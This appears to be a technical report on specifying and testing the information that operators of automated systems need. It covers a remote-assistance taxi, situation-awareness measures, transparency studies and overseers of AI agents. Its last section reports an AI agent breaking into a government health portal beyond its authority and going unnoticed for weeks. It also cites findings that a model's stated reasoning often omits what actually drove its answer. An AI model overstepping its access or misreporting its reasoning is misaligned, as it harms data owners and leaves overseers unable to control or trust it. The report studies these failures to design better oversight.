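| Conditions | From the taxi's request until it is back in its own lane; roads with traffic at up to 50 km/h; day and night |
| No vehicle in view | The system informs the assistant that the lane is clear to 190 metres |
| Missing data | If the view is shorter than 190 metres or the newest measurement is too old, the system removes the last reading and reports "unknown" within 0.2 seconds |
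| Rationale | The 11-second calculation; assumes that oncoming vehicles do not speed up |
| Verification | Drive cars and motorcycles towards a taxi on a closed track and compare the readings with satellite positions; then cover the radar, cut the link and time the "unknown" message |

The rationale and the verification method go beside the "shall" statements, not in them. Writing down the rationale can expose a problem that is not obvious from the numbers. A car that starts at 50 kilometres per hour and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared covers the 160 metres in less than 9 seconds. The reading would have been correct when the assistant saw it, but her approval would still have been unsafe. A more accurate reading cannot fix that, so the taxi needs its own function for abandoning the manoeuvre.

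The requirement also has to include how often the system must achieve the accuracy figure, because no test can show that it always will. If the system must achieve it on 95 percent of approaches, 59 test drives without a failure are enough for 95 percent confidence. For 99 percent of approaches, the team needs 299 test drives without a failure to have the same confidence.

### What the requirement demands of the rest of the system

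The assistant's reading depends on several pieces of equipment, usually from different teams. Engineers divide the requirement among them, which they call flowing it down:

| Part of the system | Derived requirement |
|---|---|
| Radar | Detect a motorcycle at 190 metres; measure distance to within 2 metres and speed to within 0.4 metres per second |
| Vehicle software | Send the arrival time, with the time of measurement, within 0.1 seconds |
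| Data link | Deliver each message within 0.3 seconds |
| Office software | Display it within 0.1 seconds; report "unknown" when no fresh message arrives |
| Training and procedures | Approve a path only at 11.5 seconds or more; treat "unknown" as a refusal |

The three delays add up to the permitted half-second. The two radar errors together change the arrival time of a car at the edge of the view by at most 0.49 seconds. The office software has to detect a broken link because a taxi cannot use that link to report the failure.

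The original requirement must remain in the specification, with its own test, because every team can meet its share while the assistant still gets a wrong reading. This can happen, for instance, if the clocks in the taxi and the office disagree. *10.0 Crew Interfaces*, a chapter of NASA's spaceflight standard NASA-STD-3001, sets one such end-to-end limit. When a crew flies a spacecraft by hand or monitors time-critical automatic flight, no more than 50 milliseconds may pass between a change in the vehicle's motion and the display showing it.

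If the team finds the taxi's requirement before it buys a radar, it can include the 190-metre range when it compares products. If it has already fitted the fleet with a radar that sees 120 metres, an empty view guarantees only 6.5 seconds. Changing the screen in the office would not help, but the company could replace every radar, stop asking assistants to approve such paths, or keep the taxis to streets where oncoming traffic goes no faster than 28 kilometres per hour.

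In *A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Safe Systems*, Daouk (2002) studied a tool from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, that warns controllers of conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Much of the system already existed, so she could only compare the controllers' needs with the software requirements and look for matches. Daouk warns that late work on human factors leads to delay, redesign or both, but gives no costs. She cites an estimate that projects make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions in the early conceptual stages.

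### Keeping the reasons beside the requirements

Two years after the taxi enters service, an engineer may want to save bandwidth by sending the arrival time once a second. She can use the traceability record to see what this would break. The record links each requirement to the need it came from, the design features that satisfy it, and the tests that verify it.

Leveson proposed a way to organise a whole specification around such links in *Intent specifications* (2000). Ordinary specifications move from what a system must do to how it does it. An intent specification adds why, because each level gives the reasons for the level below. Material about the operator has its own column at every level:

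| Level | Machine | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Goals, requirements, constraints | Responsibilities, requirements, interface requirements |
| 2. Principles | Control laws, division into functions | Task analysis, division of tasks, controls and displays |
| 3. Black-box behaviour | Models of inputs and outputs | Models of the operator's tasks |
| 4. Design | Software and hardware design | Interface design |
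| 5. Physical form | Code, assembly instructions | Screens and physical controls |
| 6. Operation | Error reports, change requests | Manuals, training material |

Level 0 holds the project's management plans. Other columns cover the surroundings, with the assumptions about them, and the tests.

In *An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson applied the structure to a robot for waterproofing the roughly 17,000 heat-resistant tiles under the Space Shuttle. One recorded assumption is that the motor controller can stop the robot within 0.2 seconds of a command. Three design principles link back to it, including one for what happens when the operator releases a safety switch. An engineer who wants a cheaper, slower motor controller can follow the links and see that the operator's emergency stop depends on the existing one.

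The reasons recorded for a requirement can also show where the system relies on a person. After the robot's software starts up or recovers from a temporary shutdown, it hands control to the operator. The recorded reason is that only a person can judge whether the hangar is free of obstacles or whether the recovery has fully succeeded. Without that reason, the hand-over would look like an arbitrary default. Both judgements are credited human actions, so the specification should also state what the operator must know to make them.

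Daouk extended the method to the operator's tasks. She began with principles for the controller's work and traced each to numbered requirements. One principle is that the controller should have accurate, up-to-date information and feedback on the state of the automation. She linked it to requirements that the tool warn the controller when conflict data are lost or corrupted, and that the screen show whether the tool is operating, being configured or off. The trace looks complete, but it shows only that someone judged these requirements relevant to the principle, and none of them sets a maximum age for the data or a deadline for the warning.

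Her requirements on the controllers are useful for a different reason, because they help a team notice what the controllers need to know. Controllers must not use the tool in an emergency, because its predictions assume that aircraft follow their planned routes. They must instead rely on a separate alert that uses only radar data and looks up to two minutes ahead. The controller therefore has to know which tool produced a warning, as with the two kinds of TCAS advisory. A team that put the rule only in the training manual might miss this.

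Leveson supervised Daouk's thesis and co-authored the robot study. Both works show the method can be used on a realistic system, but neither compares it with an ordinary specification. The links also take work to maintain, and an outdated link can mislead an engineer.

Some human-factors researchers would go further and include the diagrams from work domain analysis in the requirements document. They argue that text alone cannot show how a system's functions and constraints depend on one another, and that designers understand a required architecture better from a diagram. Purchasers have used such models. According to *Work Domain Analysis* (2005), DSTO, the Australian defence research organisation, used cognitive work analysis, the family of methods that includes work domain analysis, to define requirements for an F/A-18 fighter training system and to evaluate competing design proposals.

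A diagram by itself would be too imprecise to serve as a contract. It can show that a reservoir's temperature depends on the flow of water, but not how accurately an operator must know the flow, so it sets no standard that a supplier could fail to meet. It works better as part of the rationale for the requirements. If every information requirement refers to an item in the diagram, the team can find the items that have no requirement and ask whether the operator needs to know about them.

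### Tailoring a general statement

Few teams write requirements from scratch, because guides and standards offer ready-made sentences. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) explains how to adapt the general "shall" statements that MITRE collected from research. Some list several ideas, and some contradict each other, since no single system needs them all. Many include a reason, which helps an engineer decide whether the statement applies.

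One of the guide's examples is a telescope that operates itself:

- **General statement:** the automation shall communicate the context of its actions.
- **Reason:** the person can then understand the automation's reasoning.
- **Version for the telescope:** when it closes its dome, it informs the user that the cause is high wind and that the wind will probably continue.

Another general statement is that the operator must be able to redirect the automation's tasks. For the telescope, this means being able to change the scan pattern and to step in if the dome starts to close. The operator needs enough warning to step in, but the telescope example doesn't specify how much. A finished requirement might be: "At least 60 seconds before the dome starts to close, the system shall inform the operator of the wind speed, to within 1 metre per second, and of the speed at which the dome must close."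 The 60 seconds would have to come from a study of how long operators take to check the weather and respond. Sudden gusts would need a different rule, since the dome may have to close at once.

The material for tailoring comes from interviews with at least three to five experts for each role. An engineer can start with the general statements and search the interviews for details, or start with what the experts said and group it by theme. McDermott and colleagues also accept user stories, a format from agile development that states a role, what the person in that role wants, and why. In one, an army planner wants to know whether position data come from a military or a commercial source, to judge how likely an error is. This story covers the role, the content and the reason, but not the required accuracy, the maximum age of the data or what happens when the source is unknown. The guide suggests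 user stories as a possible interim step before specific requirements, and for safety-related information a team should go on to write those requirements.

The guide also gives a useful example of handling failures. Its general statement that automation should "degrade gracefully" can't be tested, but the accompanying example is more specific. When the link between an operator and an autonomous vehicle shows early signs of failing, the system should warn the operator, then estimate where the vehicle is and when contact will resume. A taxi team could turn these into requirements by specifying how early the warning must come and how far off the estimated position may be.

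### Rules that already demand operator information

Several industries oblige designers to provide information to operators, but their rules leave different amounts of work to the project:

| Rule | Where it applies | A few of its words | What the project must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-46855 | US military contracts that cite it | "operator and maintainer information requirements" | The decisions, the information and every figure |
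| 14 CFR 25.1302 | Airliners and other large aircraft certified in the US | "necessary to accomplish the defined tasks" | The tasks and what each one needs |
| NUREG-0711 | The NRC's reviews of plant designs | "achieving its purpose" | The parameters that indicate this for each function |
| Regulatory Guide 1.97 | Accident instruments at US nuclear plants | "primary information" | The manual actions on which the plant relies |
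| NASA-STD-3001 | NASA's crewed spaceflight programmes | "projection of future state" | How far ahead, and how accurately |

MIL-STD-46855 regulates the process by requiring contractors to analyse the flow of information, including decisions, before they assume any particular hardware, software or level of human involvement. If done on time, this analysis would have produced the taxi's 190-metre figure before anyone chose a radar. The aviation rule regulates the result, requiring information at a resolution and precision appropriate to the task. A certification engineer can therefore reject a cockpit that lacks this information, although the manufacturer can still argue about what is "appropriate".

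Regulatory Guide 1.97 comes closest to deriving information from a table of credited human actions. It sorts the quantities that instruments must measure during an accident into types. Type A variables give operators the information they need for specific manual actions that safety functions depend on and that have no automatic backup. These variables differ from plant to plant, so the guide's 1983 revision could not list them, and each plant has to start from its own manual actions. If designers automate an action, its measurements no longer belong to Type A. The industry standard that the guide now endorses also calls for each instrument's range, accuracy, response time and required operating life, which are much the same parts as in the taxi's record.

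The NASA standard is the most specific about automation, and gives a rationale for each requirement. Displays must indicate when a value is "stale, missing, unavailable, or unknown", because an operator may otherwise mistake an old value for a current one. Automation must report its own health and settings, and project its future state, including any expected failure or loss of performance. It must also indicate whether the person or the machine is to perform an operation at a given time. NASA added this last requirement because spaceflight has had close calls in which operators acted late. Decision aids must notify the operator when they cannot solve a problem. The 2026 taxonomy of teamwork requirements found this kind of notice very rarely.

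These rules for automation do not apply where events develop too fast for a person to intervene successfully. That exemption is sensible, but a project should have to prove with a time budget that it qualifies. The standard also doesn't define "stale" with a figure. Data half a second old may be too old for a docking manoeuvre, while an hour-old reading of the level in a waste tank may be fine, so each programme has to set its own limits.

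The main new rule for driverless vehicles is a United Nations regulation on automated driving systems. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light four-wheelers, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185. The countries concerned have six months from the UN's notice to object, so the regulation was not yet in force in October 2026. It will take effect on a set date in those that have neither objected nor opted out (United Nations, 2026). The United States does not belong to the underlying agreement.

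The regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and to demonstrate safety through a safety case. The evidence needed about operator information will therefore depend largely on what each manufacturer claims. A safety case that relies on a remote assistant to prevent a collision should include evidence that the assistant gets the necessary facts in time. If the manufacturer claims instead that its software rejects bad advice, assessors should test that claim first.

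### Faults that survive a review

Text copied from a standard looks professional and cites a respectable source, so reviewers tend to let it through. Copying can also introduce a contradiction. MITRE's guide advises designers to keep automation subordinate to the operator at all times, and also to consider giving automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. Each piece of advice suits some systems, but a specification that includes both leaves the programmer to decide whether the operator or the automation has final authority. A reviewer can catch copied text by asking which of the project's own decisions the sentence serves.

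"The system shall provide all relevant data" fails in the opposite way, because it seems to cover everything. A supplier can claim to meet it by sending 400 signals, leaving the assistant to find the one that matters. NASA's standard requires displays to present "all critical task information" at once, but it refers designers to a detailed task analysis to determine what is critical. A project specification can use such a phrase only if it comes with a finished list of that information.

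Many requirements specify the right fact but set no deadline. "The system shall warn the assistant if the link fails" could be met by a warning that arrives after a collision. Words such as "immediately" are hardly better, as Boeing's undefined "immediate action" showed. A related mistake is to report a fault only on request. An assistant who does not suspect that a camera is blinded has no reason to ask. Background details, such as an aircraft's size in Daouk's conflict tool, can be left available on request.

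Requirements that specify how to present information, but not which information to present, are the hardest fault to see because each sentence is precise. "Warnings shall appear in red, in at least 12-point type, with a tone 15 decibels above the background noise" would pass any check for testability, yet the supplier could meet it with a system whose only warning is for low tyre pressure. A reviewer can check for this fault by deleting every requirement about colour, size, sound and position, and seeing whether the remaining text still specifies what the assistant will know when the taxi requests approval for a path.

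## Testing whether operators are in fact informed

Testers can use instruments to check whether the arrival time reaches the taxi assistant's screen, but they need a trial with people to find out whether she notices it, understands it and refuses the path in time.

### Checking that the information arrives

Inspection comes first because it costs less, and because a trial with a faulty display reveals little about the participants. To check the age of the camera images, for example, a tester can put a clock in front of the taxi's camera and a synchronised clock beside the assistant's screen. A photograph of the screen and the second clock shows the image's true age, which the tester compares with the age the system displays. She repeats the check with ten taxis connected, since a network fast enough for one may be too slow for ten.

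The tester has to work at the assistant's desk and within the assistant's time limit. Suppose the taxi's classification of the van is two menus down and takes four seconds to open. An assistant who has two seconds to decide will not see it in time, even though the system sends it correctly.

### Stopping the task to ask questions

The best-studied way to find out what an operator knows is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley published in 1988. The operator works in a simulator. At a moment she cannot predict, the tester freezes the simulation, hides the displays and asks her questions, then compares her answers with what was true in the simulation. A team that has done a goal-directed task analysis can take the questions from its list of information needs. For the taxi's assistant, they might include:

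- **Level 1:** How far away is the nearest oncoming vehicle?
- **Level 2:** Has the taxi classified the van as parked or as part of a queue?
- **Level 3:** Will the motorcycle reach the van before the taxi is back in its own lane?

*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out that each question needs an answer that is clearly right or wrong. For the question about distance, the team has to decide beforehand how large an error to accept.

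Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 systematic reviews that covered more than 477 studies. They recommend the published rules for running the freezes:

- Give participants three to five practice runs.
- Wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, and leave three to six minutes between freezes, at random.
- Freeze each scenario at least two or three times, for no more than two minutes.
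- Ask about 10 to 15 questions per freeze.
- Do not add up scores across freezes or levels of awareness.

An assistant could see every vehicle but be unable to tell which one will reach the van first, and a single total could obscure that. The timing rules suit continuous work, such as air traffic control, better than a taxi's request that lasts a few seconds. A team could simulate an hour of an assistant's shift and freeze a handful of the requests. It would have to leave others uninterrupted to see whether she refuses the path, because a frozen request can't show that.

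SAGAT seems to detect differences in awareness well. Moens and colleagues report that it detected the expected difference in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used it as intended. The evidence for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it, but this is less of a worry because the reviews include more than 200 studies by many different researchers. Critics have objected that selecting results by statistical significance, as one of the reviews did, can exaggerate how well SAGAT predicts performance.

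The questions may also change what they measure, because an assistant who has just answered a question about motorcycles may start looking for them. None of 11 studies found that freezes harmed performance or raised workload, but it is still unclear whether they alter awareness. Because SAGAT hides the displays, it tests what the operator remembers, so someone who remembers little but can find any fact on the screen in half a second would score poorly.

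### Questions during the task, ratings and performance

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible while the operator answers questions, so she gets credit for knowing where to look. The tester signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when she has time, and the tester records how quickly and accurately she answers. Because she can postpone questions until a quiet moment, SPAM may miss the busy periods in which she is least informed. It detected expected differences in only 64 percent of studies, and in 6 of 15 studies it harmed performance or increased workload. Its main advantage is that it can be used when nobody can stop the task, as in real traffic, although the questions still distract the operator.

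Many teams ask operators afterwards how aware they were, often with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, a questionnaire. Most of the studies Moens and colleagues covered found no significant correlation between these ratings and SAGAT or SPAM scores. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than knowledge, and people whose session went well tend to rate themselves higher. Confidence is still worth recording next to each factual answer, because an assistant who is sure the lane is clear when it isn't will not look again. Eye trackers can show that she looked at the motorcycle, but not that she understood where it was going.

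A test can also mislead if the team measures only what operators do. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, advise military testers not to infer awareness from performance alone, because good awareness makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An uninformed assistant may also get a good result by luck. One who refuses every path would pass any trial that contained only dangerous paths, so the trial also needs safe paths, and the two kinds need separate scores.

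Acceptance should still depend on performance, because the safety case relies on the assistant's action. SAGAT is more useful for finding out why participants failed, or whether those who succeeded understood the situation.

Some jobs produce evidence of the operator's awareness without extra questions. Soldiers, for instance, already report what they observe to their commanders. Green and colleagues suggest comparing these reports with the facts of a test exercise to measure how many of 50 known items a unit reported, and how accurately and quickly. They stress that nobody has validated this measure. A taxi company could do something similar by having assistants select a reason for every refusal. An assistant who often selects "oncoming vehicle" when the lane was empty is not well informed, even though her refusals are safe.

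### How many participants an acceptance trial needs

Suppose that a share *p* of all assistants would refuse the path in a particular dangerous scenario. If the team tests *n* of them, the chance that every one refuses is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the share is at least 90 percent, the team needs a result that would have had at most a 5 percent chance if the share were only 90 percent. With no failures, this means:

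*pⁿ* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln *p*

For *p* = 0.9, the formula gives 28.4, so the team needs 29 participants. With 28, the chance of a perfect result would be 5.2 percent, and with 29 it is 4.7 percent. If the team wants to allow one failure, it needs more people:

| Share of operators the team wants to claim | Participants, if all succeed | Participants, if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
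| At least 95 percent | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99 percent | 299 | 473 |

By the same reasoning, the criterion suggested earlier, 19 successes out of 20, supports a claim of only about a 78 percent success rate, although the observed rate is 95 percent.

A trial that permits no failures often rejects good designs. If 95 percent of all assistants would succeed with a design, the chance that all 29 participants do is only 23 percent. To pass about three times in four, a design needs a success rate of about 99 percent.

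The arithmetic depends on several assumptions:

- **The participants are a random sample of the people who will do the job.** Volunteers from the day shift may be more alert than the night shift.
- **Each person counts once.** Ten assistants who each face the scenario six times produce 60 results, but they are still only ten people.
- **The trial resembles the job.** The participants should have other taxis to deal with and should not know that a hazard is coming. After the first surprise they will be on their guard, so later ones are weaker evidence.
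- **The rules stay fixed.** The team defines success in advance, doesn't drop participants who did badly, and starts counting again if it changes the design.

The result also applies only to the scenario tested. Success with a motorcycle in daylight is weak evidence of success with an unlit bicycle in the rain, so the team should test the hardest case it expects assistants to handle. If the team needs to claim success across several scenarios, it should count a participant as successful only if she succeeds in all of them.

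Even if a trial with 59 people succeeds, one operator in 20 could still fail. If assistants face a dangerous oncoming vehicle 1,000 times a year, 50 wrong approvals a year would be consistent with the claim. Supporting a claim of 99.9 percent would take 2,995 participants without a failure. A safety case that needs that much protection must therefore get some of it elsewhere, such as from the taxi's own brakes.

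### Whether more information helps

Most experiments on this question vary transparency, or how much the automation's displays show of what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested a ship's collision avoidance system. They had built its displays in layers, based on what the supervisor needs to know. They gave 34 navigators 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, at four levels of transparency.

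More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic generally worsened awareness, workload and comprehension time at every level of transparency. The exception was Level 2 awareness, where the extra information offset the complexity and navigators still understood the system's reasoning. The researchers warn developers to take care with time-critical uses. The navigators only had to interpret the displays, which is one part of a supervisor's job, so the experiment is better evidence of how well supervisors understand the system than of how well they can take over from it.

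Earlier experiments gave mixed results. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 of them and found that the benefit depended on what participants had to do:

| Participants' task | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the automation's proposals | 6 | More correct decisions in three of the four studies that measured them; no change in workload; response times varied |
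| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Moderately better awareness and performance, mostly without extra workload |
| Only monitor | 6 | No clear pattern |

Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people who did not do the job for a living, and the number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. The studies reported their statistics so differently that the reviewers could not calculate an average effect.

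*Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 paper on whether operators should choose for themselves what to see, reports that greater transparency improved the accuracy with which people used automation by *d* = 0.43 on one kind of task. The figure comes from the research team's earlier experiments, and the team used it to plan an experiment in which 73 students would choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. Here *d* appears to be the average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied between people. If the improvements follow a bell curve, about two people in three did better with more information, and the rest did no better or did worse. This is a useful average gain, but it does not guarantee that any particular operator will be well informed.

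*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which greater transparency led to more accurate use of automation, faster correct decisions and lower workload. Telling participants how confident the automation was did not improve their accuracy. The experiment did not measure situation awareness.

The strongest evidence from professionals comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator. In two of them, the displays showed what individual automatic devices, such as controllers and interlocks, were doing, and crews responded faster, detected more deviations and reported lower workload. Their self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the system reported why equipment had failed as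 well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the plant's start-up procedure, and separate displays showed its past and present activities. Awareness, workload and success in reaching the plant's goals did not improve, and crews detected fewer deviations. In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The type of automation and the position of the information both changed between the experiments, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to such agents.

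More information can also make people less critical of the automation. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while a software agent recommended route changes. In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Access to the agent's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding information that created ambiguity made them more complacent and reduced their performance. In the second, participants also had information about the alternative route. Access to the agent's reasoning then had little effect on complacency, and individual differences mattered more.

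In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) concluded from five studies that some transparency helps but too much can reduce performance. Both studies in which performance got worse were by Wright and colleagues, so the review does not independently support their finding.

The most negative recent result comes from the US Army. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 army aviators do several computer tasks at once, with automation that could take over some of the work based on an estimate of their workload. They compared displays that explained the automation's state and reasoning with displays that didn't. They also compared letting the aviators decide when to hand over a task with switching the automation on regardless.

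The explanatory displays increased workload and reduced comprehension and projection. The effect size η², the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for, was 0.35 for workload and 0.29 for awareness. Whether the aviators could choose when to hand over had a larger effect on awareness, with an η² of 0.58. The researchers recommend letting pilots choose, and showing explanations only on demand or in selected phases of a flight. The experiment was small and used laboratory tasks instead of a real aircraft, but its participants were trained aviators doing several things at once, as many operators do.

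Extra information may help people who need it for a decision they are already making, such as whether to accept a proposal, but tend to hurt when they have to read it on top of other work. This explanation fits most of these results, although none of the experiments tests it directly. It would explain why the crews in the third nuclear experiment and the army aviators did not benefit. It is also a reason to test a display under the operator's full workload, because the same display could look helpful in a trial of one task at a time.

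### When to remove information, and when to remove the decision

A trial can fail because the screen shows too much information or too little. If participants overlook the motorcycle, the team can run the scenario again with some items removed from the screen. The team can leave an item out of the design if no decision in the table needs it and participants do no worse without it, including when equipment fails. This comparison does not cover faults the team has not thought of, and neither does the smallest display generated from a formal model.

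An operator who receives ambiguous information may also need to be told how to act on it. If the taxi reports a 40 percent chance that a shape is a person, the assistant may not know what to do with the number and may simply accept the taxi's proposal. Hiding the uncertainty would be worse, because she would take the shape for a harmless object. The system can instead report both the uncertainty and the appropriate response, as in "possible person, do not approve".

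When time is short, the main display should show only what the operator needs to act. The taxi's assistant has two seconds, so she should see the arrival time and the "unknown" warning immediately. An explanation of the taxi's proposed path can be available on request for when the taxi can safely wait. But an assistant who trusts the taxi too much may never open it. A trial should record how often participants open the explanation when it would have revealed a mistake. If they rarely do, the system has to show the critical part by default.

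Over-reliance is easy to miss in an overall score. If nine out of ten paths the taxi proposes are safe, an assistant who approves everything is right 90 percent of the time. The team has to include enough unsafe paths to measure separately how often she accepts them. Unsafe paths should also be rare enough that she does not come to expect them, which makes the trial longer and more expensive.

After a failure, a team can find out whether any display would have been good enough by making the task as easy as possible. New participants get one taxi and nothing else to do, and someone tells them the critical fact in plain words as soon as the system could detect it. If they succeed, the cause was probably the display, the workload or the training, which the team can work on. If many still miss the deadline, better information won't help, and the team has to withdraw credit for the assistant's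 action, as it would if the time budget were too short. If the machine cannot make the decision safely either, the taxi should not attempt the manoeuvre.

The team should decide before the first trial how many attempts it will allow. If only 90 percent of assistants can use a design successfully, a trial of 29 people has a 4.7 percent chance of a perfect result. Five attempts with designs no better than that have a 21 percent chance of producing at least one perfect result, and a safety case that reported only the last trial would look as convincing as one for a design that passed on its first attempt.

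## Information for people who oversee AI systems

Most of the methods so far assume that engineers can describe what the machine will do in a given situation. This is harder with a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from written rules. It is harder still when the model is an agent, a program that carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as searching the web, running code and editing files. The people who supervise these systems, usually called overseers, still have to decide whether to accept an output, correct it or stop the system. A specification can require the system to provide many of the facts they need, but nobody yet knows how to supply some of the others.

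### What a specification can still require

Suppose an agent tidies a company's supplier records overnight. It is allowed to read invoices and edit records, but not to make payments or contact servers outside the company. Its supervisor looks at the results at nine in the morning.

Engineers can't list all the agent's states, as they can for a lane-keeping system, because a language model accepts any text and has billions of internal values. They can list its possible actions, however, if it can act only through tools that ordinary software controls. The specification can therefore define the agent's authority and require that "the system shall inform the supervisor within 60 seconds of any attempt to act outside this authority, whether or not the attempt succeeded." A tester can stage such attempts and time the messages. But the requirement doesn't cover every harmful action, since the agent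 could enter a wrong bank account number in an edit it is authorized to make.

The agent's competence also varies from one input to the next. It may read a thousand invoices correctly and misread another that looks just as easy. The supervisor needs to know how far to trust each result, so the specification can require calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90% of results marked "90 percent certain" are right. If only 160 of 200 such results are right, the agent is overconfident, because chance alone would hardly ever produce such a large shortfall.

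The specification can also require a warning about inputs unlike the training data. If 20 of 1,000 invoices are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will produce 67 warnings. Only 18 of these will be correct, and two unfamiliar invoices will get no warning. The requirement therefore needs a limit for each kind of error. No known method warns of every mistake, because a model can also give a wrong answer with high confidence on an input that looks ordinary.

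The supervisor might ask the agent why it changed a record, but its answer is another output that may be wrong. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may differ, but a specification should not rely on a model's explanation of its own behaviour. It can require separate software to log the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. The supervisor can then check what the agent did, although she still can't be sure why.

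If an agent took 5,000 steps overnight, an operator who read each for ten seconds would take almost 14 hours. She needs a shorter account of what changed since she last looked, which changes she can't undo, and what the agent tried to do without authority. The system can also ask for her approval before any irreversible step. It can't yet reliably forecast the next thousand steps, because the agent may change its plan after any of them.

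### An agent in the Medicare files

In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI acted without authority, and the company learned of it only in August. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. It had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

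Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, 53 days later. The discovery came from a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. By then it was too late to stop the agent, so OpenAI could only decide whom to tell and what to change.

The company took another 30 days to inform Australia. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff began to deal with the message almost 36 hours later. Better monitoring of the agent would not have shortened either delay. A table of decisions would need a separate row for who reports an incident, to whom and by when.

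The cause is only partly known. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the portal had a security flaw. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and confirmed that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI also said that the models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

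The public does not know what limits the agent's instructions set, why it continued after a refusal, or whether OpenAI had an alarm in June that failed to go off. The Australian government also wanted to know why its own systems had missed the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government commissioned a review but published only the 18 recommendations, not the findings.

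The missing information therefore explains why nobody at OpenAI reacted for 53 days, but not why the agent broke in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they interact with the internet in an unforeseen way. He said this enabled OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. This is a single case reported by the company itself, but it suggests that the alarm was feasible.

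The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. If the time limit starts when an incident is discovered, a company that rarely checks its logs can meet every deadline, so a reporting rule would also need to require monitoring.

### From responsibility gaps to requirements

An alarm for unauthorised actions would not help an overseer who has to approve the system's ordinary work. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, propose a method for such cases. They look for responsibility gaps, in which nobody can fairly answer for what a system does, for example because the person formally in charge lacks control or understanding. Their example is a law firm's AI assistant that flags risks in draft contracts and suggests revisions. The method has four steps:

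1. **Describe the system pattern.** The analyst rates as high or low how often people can intervene and how much of the system's reasoning they can see, then adds other relevant factors. The contract assistant rates low on both, and its material is highly sensitive.
2. **Describe the human roles.** The analyst records each person's authority and how she interacts with the system. A paralegal who approves suggestions is a "reviewer", and a senior lawyer who monitors the whole process is a "coordinator".
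3. **Find the responsibility gaps.** The analyst pairs the system pattern with each role, using a table of 20 typical gaps. The paralegal has an "accountability gap", because she approves revisions that she cannot properly check. The senior lawyer has an "ownership gap", because several people share responsibility and none clearly takes it.
4. **Derive the requirements.** The analyst takes the gaps into an existing requirements method. In the example, this means setting a main goal, dividing it into smaller goals, assigning each to a person or the software, and identifying obstacles. Each obstacle leads to requirements.

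The example ends with four requirements. The assistant must display source references, confidence indicators and a short summary of its reasoning for each revision, and it must keep detailed logs. The paralegal must verify the evidence before she approves a revision, and the senior lawyer must periodically audit the logs.

The first of these is close to an information requirement because it specifies content for a particular decision. But it doesn't require the confidence figures to be calibrated, and the summary may not reflect how the assistant reached its suggestion. A stricter version would read, "For each revision, the system shall give the paralegal the exact passage of law or company policy that supports it, and shall inform her if there is none." A tester could open the passages and check them.

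The senior lawyer's information gap gets less attention. The fourth step assigns the second goal to the software and gives her only the duty to audit. To take responsibility for the process, she might also need to know how many revisions the paralegal approved without opening the evidence.

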